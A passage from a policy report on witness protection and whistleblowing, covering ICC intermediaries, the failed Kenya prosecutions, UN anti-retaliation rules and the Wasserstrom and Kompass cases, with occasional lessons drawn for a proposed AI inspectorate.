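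Contracts and a code of conduct might not have prevented what went wrong in Bunia. Intermediaries 143 and 316 both had contracts, and the prosecution knew about 316's job in intelligence when it gave him one. The ICC's *Code of Conduct for Intermediaries* (2014) defines an intermediary as someone who acts "upon request" of the court or a lawyer. But 143 often identified children before investigators had asked him to, so a strict reading of that definition could exclude some of his most important work.

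It is harder to tell whether practice in the field has changed. Member states invited the court to monitor its use of intermediaries through a working group, according to the ICC's *Court's Progress Report on Working Group on Intermediaries* (2015). This shows that states were still watching the issue a year after the guidelines took effect, but not that investigators were checking witnesses more carefully. Detailed public evidence may never be available, partly because an account of how the court finds people in a particular town could help a militia find them too.

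### Could the investigation have done without them?

The prosecution argued that it had to use intermediaries because it had no police force and Ituri was dangerous. Sebire said that they were the only way to reach witnesses. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Commentary on the ICC Draft Guidelines on Intermediaries* (2011) argued that aid groups, community leaders, lawyers and journalists could play an important part in finding people willing to testify. REDRESS, a human rights organisation, pointed out that intermediaries generally act because they have a stake in justice, and that they often put themselves and their careers at risk. Rules written with only Intermediary 316 in mind could drive such people away, especially if they had to sign papers that a militia might find.

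This argument is strong when it comes to finding witnesses, because investigators who cannot visit a village need someone else to find witnesses there. The judges accepted that the security problems were extensive. They objected to how the prosecution had used intermediaries, not to its using them at all.

The prosecution's need for intermediaries is a weaker excuse for not checking the witnesses and evidence they supplied. Some checks would have been dangerous, such as asking a child's school or family about his age, but the prosecution could have made others without visiting a village. It could have examined a birth certificate more sceptically when the intermediary who had found the witness had also supplied it. It could have asked sooner why a boy had place names written on his jeans, and it could have interviewed intermediary 316's witnesses again once its own staff had concluded that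 316 was unreliable.

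## Witness interference and the collapse of the ICC's Kenya cases

In the Lubanga trial, the ICC Prosecutor's office relied on witnesses it should have doubted. In Kenya, people who had told its investigators about the violence of 2007 and 2008 refused to testify or denied in court what they had said. The Prosecutor accused six prominent Kenyans, and by April 2016 the cases against all six had failed.

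### How the court protects a witness

The Rome Statute makes the whole court responsible for protecting witnesses. The Victims and Witnesses Section, formerly the Victims and Witnesses Unit, does most of this work. It is part of the court's administration rather than the Prosecutor's office because defence witnesses may need protection too.

Judges can let a witness testify under a number, with face and voice distorted, or in closed session. Before a trial, prosecutors can ask to black out names, and if disclosing evidence would gravely endanger a witness, they can give the defence a summary instead. These measures mainly hide the witness from the public, and the court depends on the defence to keep the name confidential.

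If staying at home is too dangerous for witnesses, the section can move them and their families. The court has no territory, so its Registrar negotiates agreements with states willing to take them in, and may keep the terms confidential. Witnesses who move give up their jobs and communities, and parents and cousins who stay behind may still be within reach of whoever made the threats.

Article 70 of the statute makes it a crime to bribe a witness, obstruct testimony or retaliate against someone for testifying. The maximum sentence is five years. The court can try these offences itself, but it again needs a state to make the arrest.

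As witnesses pulled out of the Kenya cases, IWPR's *Action Urged on ICC Witness Protection* reported experts' warnings that weak security could endanger entire cases. Human Rights Watch (2016) later judged that the court had seemed unprepared for what witnesses would need.

### From six suspects to two

After Kenya announced the results of its presidential election in December 2007, violence spread through several regions, much of it along ethnic lines. Prosecution and defence later agreed that about 1,000 people had died and more than 300,000 had been displaced. According to *Statement of the Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Fatou Bensouda* (2016), the Kenyan authorities agreed to set up a special tribunal by November 2009 but never did. ICC judges authorised an investigation in March 2010, when Luis Moreno Ocampo was Prosecutor. His deputy, Fatou Bensouda, succeeded him in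 2012.

| Suspect | Position | How the case ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Henry Kosgey | Former minister | Judges rejected the charges, January 2012 |
| Hussein Ali | Former police commissioner | Judges rejected the charges, January 2012 |
| Francis Muthaura | Head of the public service | Prosecutor withdrew the charges, March 2013 |
| Uhuru Kenyatta | Deputy prime minister, president from 2013 | Prosecutor withdrew the charges, December 2014 |
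| William Ruto | Politician, deputy president from 2013 | Judges ended the trial, April 2016 |
| Joshua arap Sang | Radio journalist | Judges ended the trial, April 2016 |

Muthaura and Kenyatta were to stand trial together. According to International Justice Monitor, only one witness directly implicated Muthaura, and the Prosecutor's office decided after a review that it could no longer believe him. *ICC Needs to Restore Credibility in Kenya* adds that the witness had admitted taking a bribe. *What the ICC should learn from witness mess in Uhuru Hague case*, a commentary in the Kenyan newspaper Nation, identifies him as Witness 4 and says that, by the prosecution's account, intermediaries had bribed and threatened him. It blames his withdrawal for the failure of the Kenyatta case as well.

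Kenyatta faced five counts of crimes against humanity. Prosecutors asked the Kenyan government, which he led by then, for bank, tax, telephone and other records that might show whether he had paid for or organised violence.

On 3 December 2014 the judges refused to postpone the trial any further. They gave Bensouda a week to withdraw the charges unless the evidence had improved enough for a trial, and she withdrew them two days later. Bensouda reported at the time that the judges had also found that Kenya's conduct fell short of "good faith cooperation" and amounted to non-compliance with the statute. The court later referred Kenya to the assembly of its member states. Makokha (2019) wrote in *Experts throw Ocampo under the bus for collapse of Kenya cases* that the assembly had yet to discuss the matter.

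The finding does not establish whether the records would have incriminated Kenyatta or helped him. Because his trial never began, no court weighed the evidence against him.

### Pressure on the witnesses against Ruto and Sang

The trial of Ruto and Sang opened on 10 September 2013. Prosecutors alleged that Ruto had helped run a network that planned attacks in the Rift Valley, and that Sang had encouraged the violence in coded language on his radio programme. The first witness took the stand a week later. According to the presiding judge, Chile Eboe-Osuji, people hostile to the trial immediately began publishing online what they believed to be witnesses' identities.

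Bloggers could often only guess who the witnesses were, but even a wrong guess could endanger someone who had never spoken to the court, and a correct guess undid the protection of a pseudonym. Names could also get out in other ways. Many witnesses came to the Prosecutor through earlier Kenyan inquiries, which leaked, according to the Nation commentary. The experts who later reviewed the cases for the Prosecutor said that people followed the Prosecutor's staff in Kenya, which put anyone the staff met at risk. The judge also cited a 2011 Kenyan newspaper report that hackers had stolen witnesses' emails.

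Most of the pressure came from people the witnesses lived among. Relatives urged them to stop cooperating. At public prayer rallies, politicians and community leaders called them liars, and some witnesses were shunned. Eboe-Osuji also described evidence of a coordinated attempt to bribe witnesses not to appear. Some witnesses had helped to bribe others.

He gave the government much of the blame for the atmosphere. In September 2013 Kenya's parliament voted in favour of leaving the ICC, and the government then asked the UN Security Council to suspend the cases. Both steps were legal, but a farmer deciding whether to testify against the deputy president could see from them that the state supported the accused.

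By Bensouda's count, 17 people who had agreed to testify against Ruto and Sang withdrew their cooperation. Eboe-Osuji counted nine who had withdrawn or broken off contact. One of them later agreed to testify, and the other eight never appeared. The counts probably differ because some of Bensouda's 17 did appear after being ordered to. The International Bar Association (2013) had listed the lack of a subpoena power among the court's problems with witnesses, but Bensouda persuaded the judges to order reluctant witnesses to testify. The orders brought them to court but did not get them to repeat what they had told investigators.

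Reports of deaths are harder to interpret. UN News' *‘Dark day for justice’ says ICC Prosecutor, dropping charges against Kenyan President* reports that, when Bensouda dropped the Kenyatta case, she said several people who might have had important evidence about him had died and others were "too terrified to testify". This does not establish how they died. Nation's *As Ruto savours victory, Bensouda’s witnesses claim could tilt scale* describes the murder of Meshack Yebei in late 2014, after which there had been no known investigation. Ruto's lawyers said that Yebei was one of their own witnesses, so it would be rash to assume that someone killed him to help Ruto.

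### The fight over earlier statements

Several witnesses had given investigators detailed accounts before they changed their minds. Prosecutors asked the court to accept the earlier accounts as evidence of the events they described. The court normally expects witnesses to testify in the courtroom, where the defence can challenge them. But in November 2013 member states had amended Rule 68, which governs recorded testimony, to cover witnesses who had suffered interference.

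On 19 August 2015 a majority of the trial judges admitted the unsworn statements of five witnesses. The prosecution had already put 21 items of evidence of interference on the record, totalling about 288 pages, and offered some 1,670 more pages. The judges found improper interference with at least four witnesses. The Standard's *Anti-ICC push triggered by witness tampering claims* quotes two of the judges, who wrote that the interference looked like an attempt "to methodically target witnesses".

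On 12 February 2016, the appeals judges unanimously reversed the decision (ICC, *Ruto and Sang case*, 2016). They did so because the trial had begun two months before the amendment, and the statute forbids applying a new rule retroactively to the detriment of an accused person. They left the findings of interference in place.

The ruling protected a sound principle, since an accused person should know at the start of a trial what evidence the court can use. But it excluded the main evidence that Sang had incited violence on air, which was the earlier statement of Witness 789, who had since disowned all of it under oath. Without that statement, almost nothing supported that part of the prosecution's case.

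An AI inspectorate could avoid this problem by deciding, before it has any cases, when it may use a statement that an engineer later withdraws. It could also have a judge question a frightened witness early, with a lawyer present for whoever might later be accused. The ICC's statute allows something like this when testimony may not be available later.

### How the trial ended

The prosecution finished presenting its evidence in September 2015, and the defence asked the judges to end the trial without hearing the defence's case. The judges agreed by two to one in the ICC's *Decision on Defence Applications for Judgments of Acquittal* (2016), but the two in the majority had different reasons.

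Judge Robert Fremr thought the evidence too weak to require a defence. He agreed that there had been a "disturbing level of interference" but did not think it had invalidated the trial. He would normally have acquitted both men. He accepted a lesser outcome because they had profited from the interference, although nobody had shown that they took part in it.

Eboe-Osuji agreed that the case was weak but could not tell whether no better evidence existed or prosecutors had salvaged what they could while others frightened witnesses away. He wanted to declare a mistrial, partly because an acquittal would reward the people who had interfered and encourage others to copy them. He too stressed that no evidence showed that Ruto or Sang had ordered the interference, and the prosecution conceded the point.

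Judge Olga Herrera Carbuccia dissented and would have continued the trial. The majority dismissed the charges but left prosecutors free to bring them again if they found new evidence. The Prosecutor's office closed its Kenya investigation in November 2023 without bringing them again.

### Prosecuting the people accused of interference

The court issued an Article 70 warrant for Walter Barasa in 2013 and another for Philip Kipkoech Bett and the lawyer Paul Gicheru in March 2015. It kept the second warrant secret until 10 September 2015, the day the prosecution finished presenting its case against Ruto and Sang. If the warrants were meant to deter others from approaching witnesses in that trial, they came late. In April 2016 Bensouda was still calling on Kenya to hand over all three men.

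Prosecutors had a reason to hesitate before accusing people of corrupting witnesses. A defence lawyer named Kaufman told The Standard that such accusations may prejudice the accused in the main trial and even cause a mistrial. But if prosecutors wait, witnesses who hear of a bribe or threat and see no one arrested have less reason to trust the court.

Gicheru surrendered in the Netherlands in November 2020, more than five years after the warrant. The charges published by the ICC (2023) set out the alleged corruption witness by witness. In a filing published by the ICC (2022), the defence replied that the prosecution's witnesses were unreliable and had "schemed together on how to secure benefits from the ICC". His trial opened in February 2022, and the lawyers made their closing statements in June.

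Gicheru died at his home in Nairobi in September 2022, before the judges reached a verdict. The first post-mortem results were inconclusive, according to media reports cited by Human Rights Watch (2022). The judges ended the case on 14 October because the court has no jurisdiction over a dead person.

In a post on the international law blog EJIL:Talk!, legal scholars urged the court to investigate the death itself. They also wanted Karim Khan, who had been Ruto's defence lawyer and was by then the Prosecutor, to hand strategic decisions in the matter to others. allAfrica's *ICC Closes Kenya Case but Pursuing 2 Fugitives for Witness Tampering* (2025) reported that Barasa and Bett were still at large in December 2025.

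Accusations of witness interference are common at the ICC. Open Society Justice Initiative's *Witness Interference in Cases before the ICC* (2016) found them in at least eight cases that had reached the trial stage. The only exception it named was a case in which the defendant pleaded guilty. By then prosecutors had brought three sets of charges for interference. Two of these, one against Barasa and the other against Gicheru and Bett, arose from the trial of Ruto and Sang, and neither had led to a conviction.

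The remaining set arose from the trial of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician accused of crimes in the Central African Republic. In October 2016 judges convicted him, his lead lawyer and three others over the bribery and coaching of 14 defence witnesses. Prosecutors had recorded phone calls and records of money transfers, so they did not need to rely on the word of people who had admitted lying for pay. Bemba was already in the court's detention centre, and the states where the other four were staying had arrested them.

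In the Kenyan cases, by contrast, the accused stayed free, two of them led the government, and the people suspected of bribery lived in Kenya. Article 70 gave the court the same powers in both situations, but they differed in whether states would make the arrests and whether evidence of the payments existed outside the suspects' reach.

### Why the cases failed

Bensouda blamed a "perfect storm" of interference and politics. Kenyatta's lawyer, Steven Kay, blamed the Prosecutor's office for building a case on rumour and on witnesses it should have known were liars. Bensouda had asked Brenda Hollis, Robert Reid and Dior Fall, outside experts who had worked at other international criminal tribunals, to examine the office's own part in the failure. They interviewed 30 current and former staff and delivered their report in February 2018.

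Bensouda published a five-page summary of the external experts' report in November 2019 and kept about 90 pages confidential. In *Statement of the Prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, on external expert review*, she accepted the report's "essential thrust" but doubted whether the record fully supported some of its findings.

The experts thought it "very possible" that the prosecution would have succeeded against Ruto without witness interference, but "much less likely" that it would have won the other cases. That judgement fits the known facts reasonably well. The prosecution had one direct witness against Muthaura. One bribe is enough to end a case that depends on a single person, and prosecutors would have been taking a large risk even without a bribe.

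Most of the criticism concerned Moreno Ocampo's time in charge. The experts thought he chose his suspects first and made his staff fit the evidence to them. He also imposed deadlines that had little to do with the state of the evidence, and reacted angrily to people who disagreed. The office put off investigating inside Kenya until after the hearings on whether to confirm the charges. By then support for the court was eroding and witnesses were harder to approach.

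Moreno Ocampo called the review biased because the experts had never interviewed him. He said his investigators and prosecutors had proposed the suspects and that the experts should have concentrated on interference. According to Journalists for Justice, a Kenyan organisation that reports on the court, the experts also did not take up an offer of help from Fergal Gaynor, who had represented victims in the Kenyatta case. These omissions weaken the findings about Moreno Ocampo's conduct more than those about the evidence, which the experts could check in the files.

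The criticism has some support from a case outside Kenya, which the Kenyan government's campaign could hardly have affected. In 2019 ICC judges acquitted Laurent Gbagbo, a former president of Côte d'Ivoire, and one of his ministers after hearing only the prosecution's side. One of the majority's reasons was that prosecutors had not built the case from the evidence.

But weak preparation does not explain why 17 people changed their minds about testifying against Ruto and Sang. The experts accepted that interference had been pervasive and successful. Unlike the trial judges, they attributed it to the suspects themselves, although the published summary does not give the evidence for this. They also thought the office had badly underestimated the threat and opened comprehensive Article 70 investigations too late. Bensouda said intimidation had begun before the investigation did, so the office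 had reason to expect it.

Protection also affected the quality of the evidence. Most of the key witnesses were insiders who were close enough to the alleged planning to describe it, and the experts thought their credibility had been doubtful from the start. The court had housed some of them in the same places for long periods, where they could have compared stories. A defence lawyer could argue that two accounts matched because the witnesses had talked to each other. The experts concluded that the office had needed more independent evidence to support these witnesses' accounts.

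Much of that evidence was in Kenyan government files. According to the experts, Kenya refused some requests for help and attached unworkable conditions to others. Prosecutors needed records to check insiders' accounts, but the government withheld many of those records, and insiders increasingly refused to talk. Kenya's ambassador, Lawrence Lenayapa, told member states in 2019 that the review confirmed his country's doubts about how prosecutors had investigated. Both complaints can be right, and a government's refusal does more damage to a case that already lacks documents. An AI inspectorate therefore has good reason to copy computing logs before it accuses anyone.

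The experts also recommended that the office investigate interference with witnesses. Bensouda declined to commit to this, saying she lacked the resources to open Article 70 investigations in every situation. She suggested the office could ask the states concerned to prosecute such offences on their own territory. In the Kenya cases, that would have meant relying on a government led by two of the accused.

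## Protection against retaliation in the United Nations

Witnesses in Kenya had reason to fear the state, but someone who works for the United Nations and reports a colleague is more likely to fear their employer. The UN has had a written procedure for such cases since December 2005, when the Secretary-General issued it as a bulletin, an internal rule that binds UN staff. The Secretary-General replaced that bulletin in January 2017 and revised the replacement in November. The UN staff handbook lists the revised version as active.

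The Ethics Office runs the procedure and also advises staff on matters such as gifts and outside jobs. In 2025 it had 12 posts and covered about 46,800 people. It leaves investigations to the UN's investigators at OIOS and can only recommend remedies, which managers accept or reject.

### Who qualifies, and for what

The 2005 bulletin covered staff members, interns and UN Volunteers. *Protection against retaliation*, the UN Ethics Office's summary for staff, now also lists individual contractors and consultants. People who work for other employers get much less protection. Under the UN's January 2017 bulletin, *Protection against retaliation for reporting misconduct*, a UN official who retaliates against a supplier's employee for reporting misconduct may be disciplined, but the employee has no right to use the bulletin's procedure. The bulletin also offers no protection to employees sacked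 by the supplier itself. An AI inspectorate that copied this policy would protect its own staff, but the engineers most likely to report a breach would work for the developers and would need protection under national law.

The UN protects people who report misconduct or cooperate with an authorised audit or investigation. In 2005 a report had to concern a staff member's breach of UN rules. The January 2017 text also covered wrongdoing by anyone else if it would be "manifestly harmful" to the organisation. The person must report in good faith within six years of learning of the misconduct and supply information that supports a reasonable belief that it happened. Passing on a rumour is not protected, and knowingly making a false report is itself misconduct.

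Staff should normally report inside the UN, for instance to OIOS or the head of their department. The January 2017 text protects someone who goes outside, say to a journalist or a national prosecutor, only if they meet all of these conditions:

- The disclosure is necessary to avoid a significant threat to public health and safety, substantive damage to the UN's operations, or a violation of national or international law.
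- Internal channels are not possible. The person has grounds to expect retaliation from whoever should receive the report, or that person is likely to hide or destroy evidence, or the UN has already had the same information for six months without telling the reporter in writing where the matter stands.
- The person accepts no payment or other benefit for the disclosure.

Six months of silence is probably the easiest ground to prove, because the reporter need only show that no letter came. But it does not help someone who learns of an ongoing abuse. That person must instead predict that they would face retaliation or that evidence would be destroyed, and finds out only after reporting whether the Ethics Office agrees.

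### From complaint to remedy

UN Today, a magazine for UN staff, gives the example of a staff member who reports procurement fraud to OIOS. After OIOS starts interviewing people, managers take away her duties and the staff she supervises. She has six months from learning of these changes to ask the Ethics Office for protection.

The office first reviews whether she engaged in a protected activity and whether there is a prima facie case that it contributed to what happened to her. A prima facie case is one with enough evidence, if nobody rebuts it, to make the complaint worth investigating. Her report need not have been the only reason for the decision. The office aims to finish this review within 30 days of receiving all the information it requested.

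If she passes, the case goes to OIOS, which should try to report within 120 days under the January 2017 text. Meanwhile, the Ethics Office may recommend that the Secretary-General suspend the decision she complained about. With her consent, it may also recommend a temporary transfer or special leave on full pay.

The burden of proof now moves to the administration, which must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken away her duties even if she had reported nothing. This standard is stricter than the World Bank's "more likely than not". A manager could probably meet it if he had circulated a reorganisation plan before she went to OIOS, but he would struggle if he had written down his reasons afterwards.

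The January 2017 text also gave the administration a second defence, which was to show that it had not acted to punish, intimidate or injure the whistleblower. It made such a purpose part of the definition of retaliation, which in 2005 had covered any harmful action taken because of a report. A manager who moved a whistleblower only to calm a quarrelling office could have retaliated under the 2005 wording but not under the new one. According to the Ethics Office's latest annual report, however, the administration has to prove both defences, so a manager's good intentions would not be enough by themselves.

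The Ethics Office reviews the OIOS report and supporting documents itself, then decides whether retaliation took place. If it finds retaliation, it can recommend that the department reverse the retaliatory decision, reinstate the person or, if she asks, move her away from the manager who retaliated. It can also recommend disciplinary action. The head of department has 30 days to answer in writing. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the office can refer the matter to the Secretary-General, who has another 30 days to respond.

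Someone whose complaint fails at the preliminary stage has 30 days to ask for a review by the alternate chair of the UN's Ethics Panel, which is made up of the heads of the UN's ethics offices. In 2025 the alternate chair came first from UN-Women and then from the UN Development Programme. The Ethics Office must follow the reviewer's recommendation, including any recommendation to send the case to OIOS.

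The UN can also act before anyone retaliates. If OIOS thinks a report puts the reporter at risk, it may tell the Ethics Office with the reporter's consent, and the Ethics Office may ask senior managers to monitor the reporter's workplace. UN Today adds that staff can notify the head of their organisation in writing that they have made a report, which obliges the head to monitor the situation. Each of these steps reduces the reporter's confidentiality, because a manager cannot watch for retaliation against someone without learning that the person may be a target, and usually why.

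### How often complaints succeed

The UN Ethics Office's *Activities of the Ethics Office* (2026) gives these figures for the past five years.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All enquiries about retaliation | 128 | 139 | 184 | 219 | 284 |
| Preliminary reviews started | 37 | 50 | 54 | 56 | 72 |
| Preliminary reviews completed | 34 | 45 | 40 | 55 | 49 |
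| Prima facie cases found | 3 | 11 | 3 | 12 | 10 |
| Retaliation confirmed after investigation | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Over the five years the office completed 223 preliminary reviews, found 39 prima facie cases and confirmed retaliation 14 times. Most complaints therefore fail before any investigation, but those that are investigated succeed much more often. In 2025 the office received ten investigation reports from OIOS and found retaliation in five of the cases.

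A complaint can fail the preliminary review even if a manager behaved badly. The mistreatment may have been real but unrelated to a report, or the complainant may have reported something the policy does not cover. The office refers concerns outside its remit to others, such as the UN's ombudsman or its legal aid office for staff.

Enquiries have more than doubled since 2021, and 182 of those in 2025 were requests for advice. The growth could reflect more retaliation or greater awareness of the office, which has been trying to reach staff in field missions. It conducted 37% of its preliminary reviews for field-based staff. The figures omit anyone too frightened to ask or who left the UN quietly.

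Complainants can wait a long time, despite targets of 30 days for a preliminary review and 120 for an investigation. Of the five cases of retaliation that the office confirmed in 2025, three had started in 2023 and one in 2024. The annual report also omits the number of confirmed victims who got their jobs or duties back, which is probably the figure a prospective whistleblower would most like to know.

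Staff of the UN Secretariat who ask for a review of an Ethics Office decision rarely succeed. In 2025, alternate chairs of the panel handled 28 such requests, including 13 left over from earlier years. They upheld the Ethics Office 17 times and overruled it twice, and seven requests were still pending when the report was published. The director of the Ethics Office, who chairs the panel and reviews decisions made by the ethics offices of other UN agencies, overturned four of the ten he completed. The Secretariat's office may make fewer mistakes, but the alternate chairs may also find it awkward to overrule a director who will review their own decisions. The numbers are too small to tell.

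### James Wasserstrom in Kosovo

James Wasserstrom headed an office that oversaw publicly owned companies for UNMIK, the UN mission that then administered Kosovo. According to the UN Appeals Tribunal's *Wasserstrom v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2014), he reported misconduct to OIOS and cooperated with it, and the Secretary-General's lawyers said he made his reports between February and May 2007. His contract with the mission was due to end on 30 June because UNMIK had decided to close his office.

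On 24 May he agreed to work for Kosovo's post and telecommunications company and for Pristina airport, two of the companies he had been overseeing. He did not first ask for advice on whether this was a conflict of interest. The mission began an investigation, and the judges later thought it appropriate for his supervisors to question the deal.

The investigation was unusually harsh for a conflict of interest. Officers stopped him at the Greek border, took his passport and UN pass, and escorted him back to his apartment under armed guard. They searched his home and car. The mission sealed his office with crime-scene tape and put up posters with his photograph to keep him out of its headquarters.

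He complained to the Ethics Office on 3 June 2007. In July the office found a prima facie case, because the mission's actions were out of proportion to his alleged wrongdoing and linked to his cooperation with OIOS. It sent the complaint to OIOS for investigation, and he stayed on special leave with full pay in the meantime.

OIOS reported in April 2008, almost nine months later. It found that the mission had already decided to close his office and let his contract lapse when he cooperated with OIOS, so those decisions could not be retaliation. It considered the inquiry into his new job justified. Taking his passport, searching his home, displaying the posters and sealing the office "appeared to be excessive", but OIOS found no evidence that they were retaliatory. The Ethics Office accepted this and told him there had been no retaliation. When he sent a list of errors in the report and asked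 the Ethics Office to continue, it replied that the 2005 bulletin did not envisage any further action.

Staff can take disputes with the organisation to the UN Dispute Tribunal, which upheld Wasserstrom's complaint in June 2012. The OIOS report did not match its own annexes, which contained summaries of interviews and some documents. The tribunal held that the Ethics Office should have looked into the inconsistencies instead of accepting OIOS's conclusion.

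He won only part of his case. In March 2013 the tribunal decided he had not proved that closing his office and ending his assignment were retaliation. The mission had decided on the closure in October 2006, following a recommendation from July 2005. The tribunal never found that a message he sent on 10 October 2006 was a protected report. If it had, his reporting might have come before the closure decision. It awarded him $50,000 for the Ethics Office's failure to examine his case properly and the distress and humiliation this caused him. It added $15,000 towards his costs because the Secretary-General had persistently refused to obey its orders to disclose documents.

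### Why he lost on appeal

Both sides appealed. Wasserstrom wanted two years' salary and more for the loss of his post. The Secretary-General argued that the tribunal should never have heard the case.

UN staff can challenge only an "administrative decision", meaning one made by the administration in an individual case that has direct legal consequences for the person's terms of employment. On 27 June 2014 the Appeals Tribunal held, by two judges to one, that the Ethics Office could only make recommendations. The office's finding of no retaliation was therefore not an administrative decision, and no judge could review it. The ruling overturned the $50,000 award. The judges unanimously let him keep the $15,000 because they considered the refusal to disclose documents deliberate and vexatious.

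The dissenting judge, Mary Faherty, pointed out that the finding ended his complaint and closed off every remedy in the bulletin, including reinstatement. She considered this a direct consequence for his employment. Her argument seems stronger on this point. The majority itself noted that the Ethics Office, having found no retaliation, made no recommendation to management, so it is odd to treat the finding as a recommendation.

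The majority's stronger argument was that Wasserstrom could have challenged the mission's own decisions as retaliatory. Staff must first request a management evaluation, an internal review of the decision, and the majority said he had never done so. He replied that he had filed an appeal in October 2008 with the Joint Appeals Board, part of the UN's earlier justice system.

Seven years after the border stop and the searches, the reversal left no ruling in force on whether the mission had carried them out in retaliation. OIOS had called some of them excessive.

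### What later rules repaired

In a separate 2014 judgment, summarised in the United Nations' *2014-UNAT-475, Gehr*, the Appeals Tribunal applied the same reasoning to a finding of no prima facie case. Staff therefore could not challenge the Ethics Office's decision before a judge at either stage.

The United Nations bulletin of January 2017 changed some of this by letting a person in Gehr's position have the alternate chair of the Ethics Panel review the decision. The review can be slow to start. When Emma Reilly, a UN human rights officer, asked for one in October 2019, the UN reassigned it twice before anyone carried it out, according to the UN Appeals Tribunal's *2025-UNAT-1559* (2025).

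The bulletin also fixed the fault that the Dispute Tribunal had found in Wasserstrom's case. The Ethics Office must now examine the documents behind an OIOS report. If the office finds retaliation and managers ignore its recommendations, the victim can challenge their inaction before the tribunal, provided that it affects the terms of his employment. This right was partly established already, because the Secretary-General's lawyers had accepted in 2014 that staff could challenge what managers did with a recommendation.

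Wasserstrom would gain little from the review by the alternate chair, because it is for people whose complaints fail at the preliminary stage, and his failed later, after the investigation. The January 2017 text puts the majority's view into the rules by expressly barring staff from challenging the Ethics Office's recommendations before the tribunal. The office's current summary for staff mentions review only where the office finds no prima facie case.

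The other route remains open, so a staff member who expects to contest retaliation should challenge the harmful decision itself by the separate deadline, without waiting for the Ethics Office. This is cumbersome, and it works better for a dismissal than for some of what happened in Kosovo. The Secretary-General's lawyers argued that UNMIK had no control over the international prosecutors and judges involved in the inquiry. If that is right, a search they authorised might not count as anyone's administrative decision.

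### Anders Kompass and the Bangui notes

In May and June 2014, a UN human rights officer and UNICEF staff interviewed six boys in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. The boys said that international peacekeepers had sexually abused them, or that they had seen soldiers abuse other children, in exchange for food or small amounts of cash. Most of the soldiers they accused were French. The Security Council had authorised the French force, but the UN did not command it.

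The officer emailed her interview notes to the UN human rights office in Geneva at the end of June. They reached Anders Kompass, who directed the office's field operations. He soon told France's diplomatic mission in Geneva about the allegations and gave it a copy of the notes that still contained the children's names.

About seven months later, senior officials began to ask whether he had leaked the notes. Zeid Ra'ad al-Hussein, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had his deputy ask Kompass to resign, but Kompass refused. In March and April 2015 the Secretary-General's chief of staff arranged meetings about him at Zeid's request. The head of OIOS and the director of the Ethics Office attended. Zeid then asked OIOS to investigate Kompass and asked for his suspension. The UN suspended him, but the Dispute Tribunal later lifted the suspension.

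Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon set up an independent panel in June 2015, chaired by Marie Deschamps, a former judge of the Supreme Court of Canada. The panel's report, *Taking Action on Sexual Exploitation and Abuse by Peacekeepers* (Deschamps, Jallow and Sooka, 2015), described a betrayal of the children, first by the soldiers and then by those who failed to respond. On the day the UN published it, Ban conceded that the organisation had failed to respond meaningfully, according to UN News' *Ban vows to act quickly after report finds UN failed to respond* (2015).

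The UN later sent the panel's report to the General Assembly as *Report of an independent review on sexual exploitation and abuse* (2016). The panel found that the head of the UN mission in Bangui had known of the allegations and done nothing to stop the abuse. The panel also found that Kompass had acted within his authority, because staff of the human rights office are expected to share information with national authorities and often raise abuses with them privately.

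The panel then considered whether senior officials had abused their authority, which it defined as improper use of a position that harmed a person or the organisation. It reached different conclusions about the people involved in the case against Kompass:

- The head of OIOS, Carman Lapointe, had abused her authority. She had bypassed her office's own procedures to open the investigation herself, and had not asked obvious questions about whether it was justified.
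- The director of the Ethics Office should have left the meetings once the talk turned to Kompass's conduct, since her office exists partly to protect whistleblowers. She had made no decisions about him, so this was not an abuse of authority.
- Zeid had been determined to pursue Kompass and had assumed that he had some hidden personal motive. But the officials he approached were of similar rank and could be expected to act independently, so he had not abused his authority either.

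Kompass was still under investigation when the panel reported. OIOS cleared him after nine months. International Business Times UK quoted the letter he received, which stated that the evidence "does not substantiate the reported misconduct".

### Did he put the children at risk?

Zeid denied that he had been vindictive. He argued that Kompass had endangered the victims by not removing their names and other details, according to Fox News' *Independent panel blasts U.N. for inaction and cover-up in sex abuse cases*. Kompass said that the children's welfare had been his priority and that he was just doing his job.

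Zeid's objection is serious. The children lived in or around a camp for displaced people, near the soldiers they had accused, and Kompass gave their names to the soldiers' own government. France could have told the army to stop the abuse without knowing who the boys were. Kompass could have sent the allegations without the names first, then supplied the names once the children were somewhere safe.

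The panel replied that the UN had not behaved as if sharing the names put the boys in danger. The organisation knew by August 2014 that France had the names, but nobody looked for the boys or assessed their safety until May 2015, after the press had reported the story. The administration's concern therefore came late, although this does not prove that the children were safe in the meantime.

To prosecute anyone, France also needed more than a general allegation. Its investigators reached the Central African Republic around the summer of 2014, and the UN took almost a year to let the human rights officer take part in the French proceedings. In July 2015 the Secretary-General waived her immunity and agreed to hand over the same notes, again unredacted. UNICEF had located the children by then, so the UN could release the names more safely than Kompass could have a year earlier. An AI inspectorate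 will sometimes hold names that a national authority needs, and its rules should settle in advance who may release them and what protection the people concerned must have first.

### Whether the policy would have covered him

The panel cleared Kompass because speaking to governments was part of his job, a defence that would not help an accountant or a security guard. He would have had a harder case under the retaliation policy. The 2005 bulletin, then in force, protected reports about UN staff, but the boys had accused soldiers outside the UN's command. The wider 2017 wording might cover reports about such soldiers.

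Kompass would also have had to meet the conditions for going outside the UN. He could easily have argued that the disclosure was necessary to stop violations of the law. But because he went to the French long before six months had passed, under the 2017 text he would have had to show that he expected retaliation if he reported internally or that someone was likely to conceal evidence. The panel found that the mission's head of human rights had deliberately obscured the allegations by including them in broader reports. That would have helped Kompass's case if he had known about it in July 2014.

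If he had asked for protection in the spring of 2015, his request would have gone to the Ethics Office, whose director had attended the meetings about him, and then to OIOS, which was investigating him. To address such conflicts, the January 2017 text lets the director of the Ethics Office pass a case to another reviewer, and lets the office recommend that the Secretary-General appoint investigators from outside OIOS. Both steps depend on officials recognising a conflict of interest, and the panel found that neither the director nor the head of OIOS had done so in 2015.

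## The UN human rights office and the names of Chinese activists

The UN human rights office used to confirm activists' names to governments, and the UN says it stopped only in 2015. That year, Zeid Ra'ad al-Hussein, who led the office as High Commissioner, pursued Anders Kompass, whom he faulted for giving France the names of children who had accused French soldiers. Emma Reilly, a lawyer on the office's staff, had objected in 2013 to confirming activists' names to China. The UN dismissed her in 2021.

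### What the Chinese mission asked

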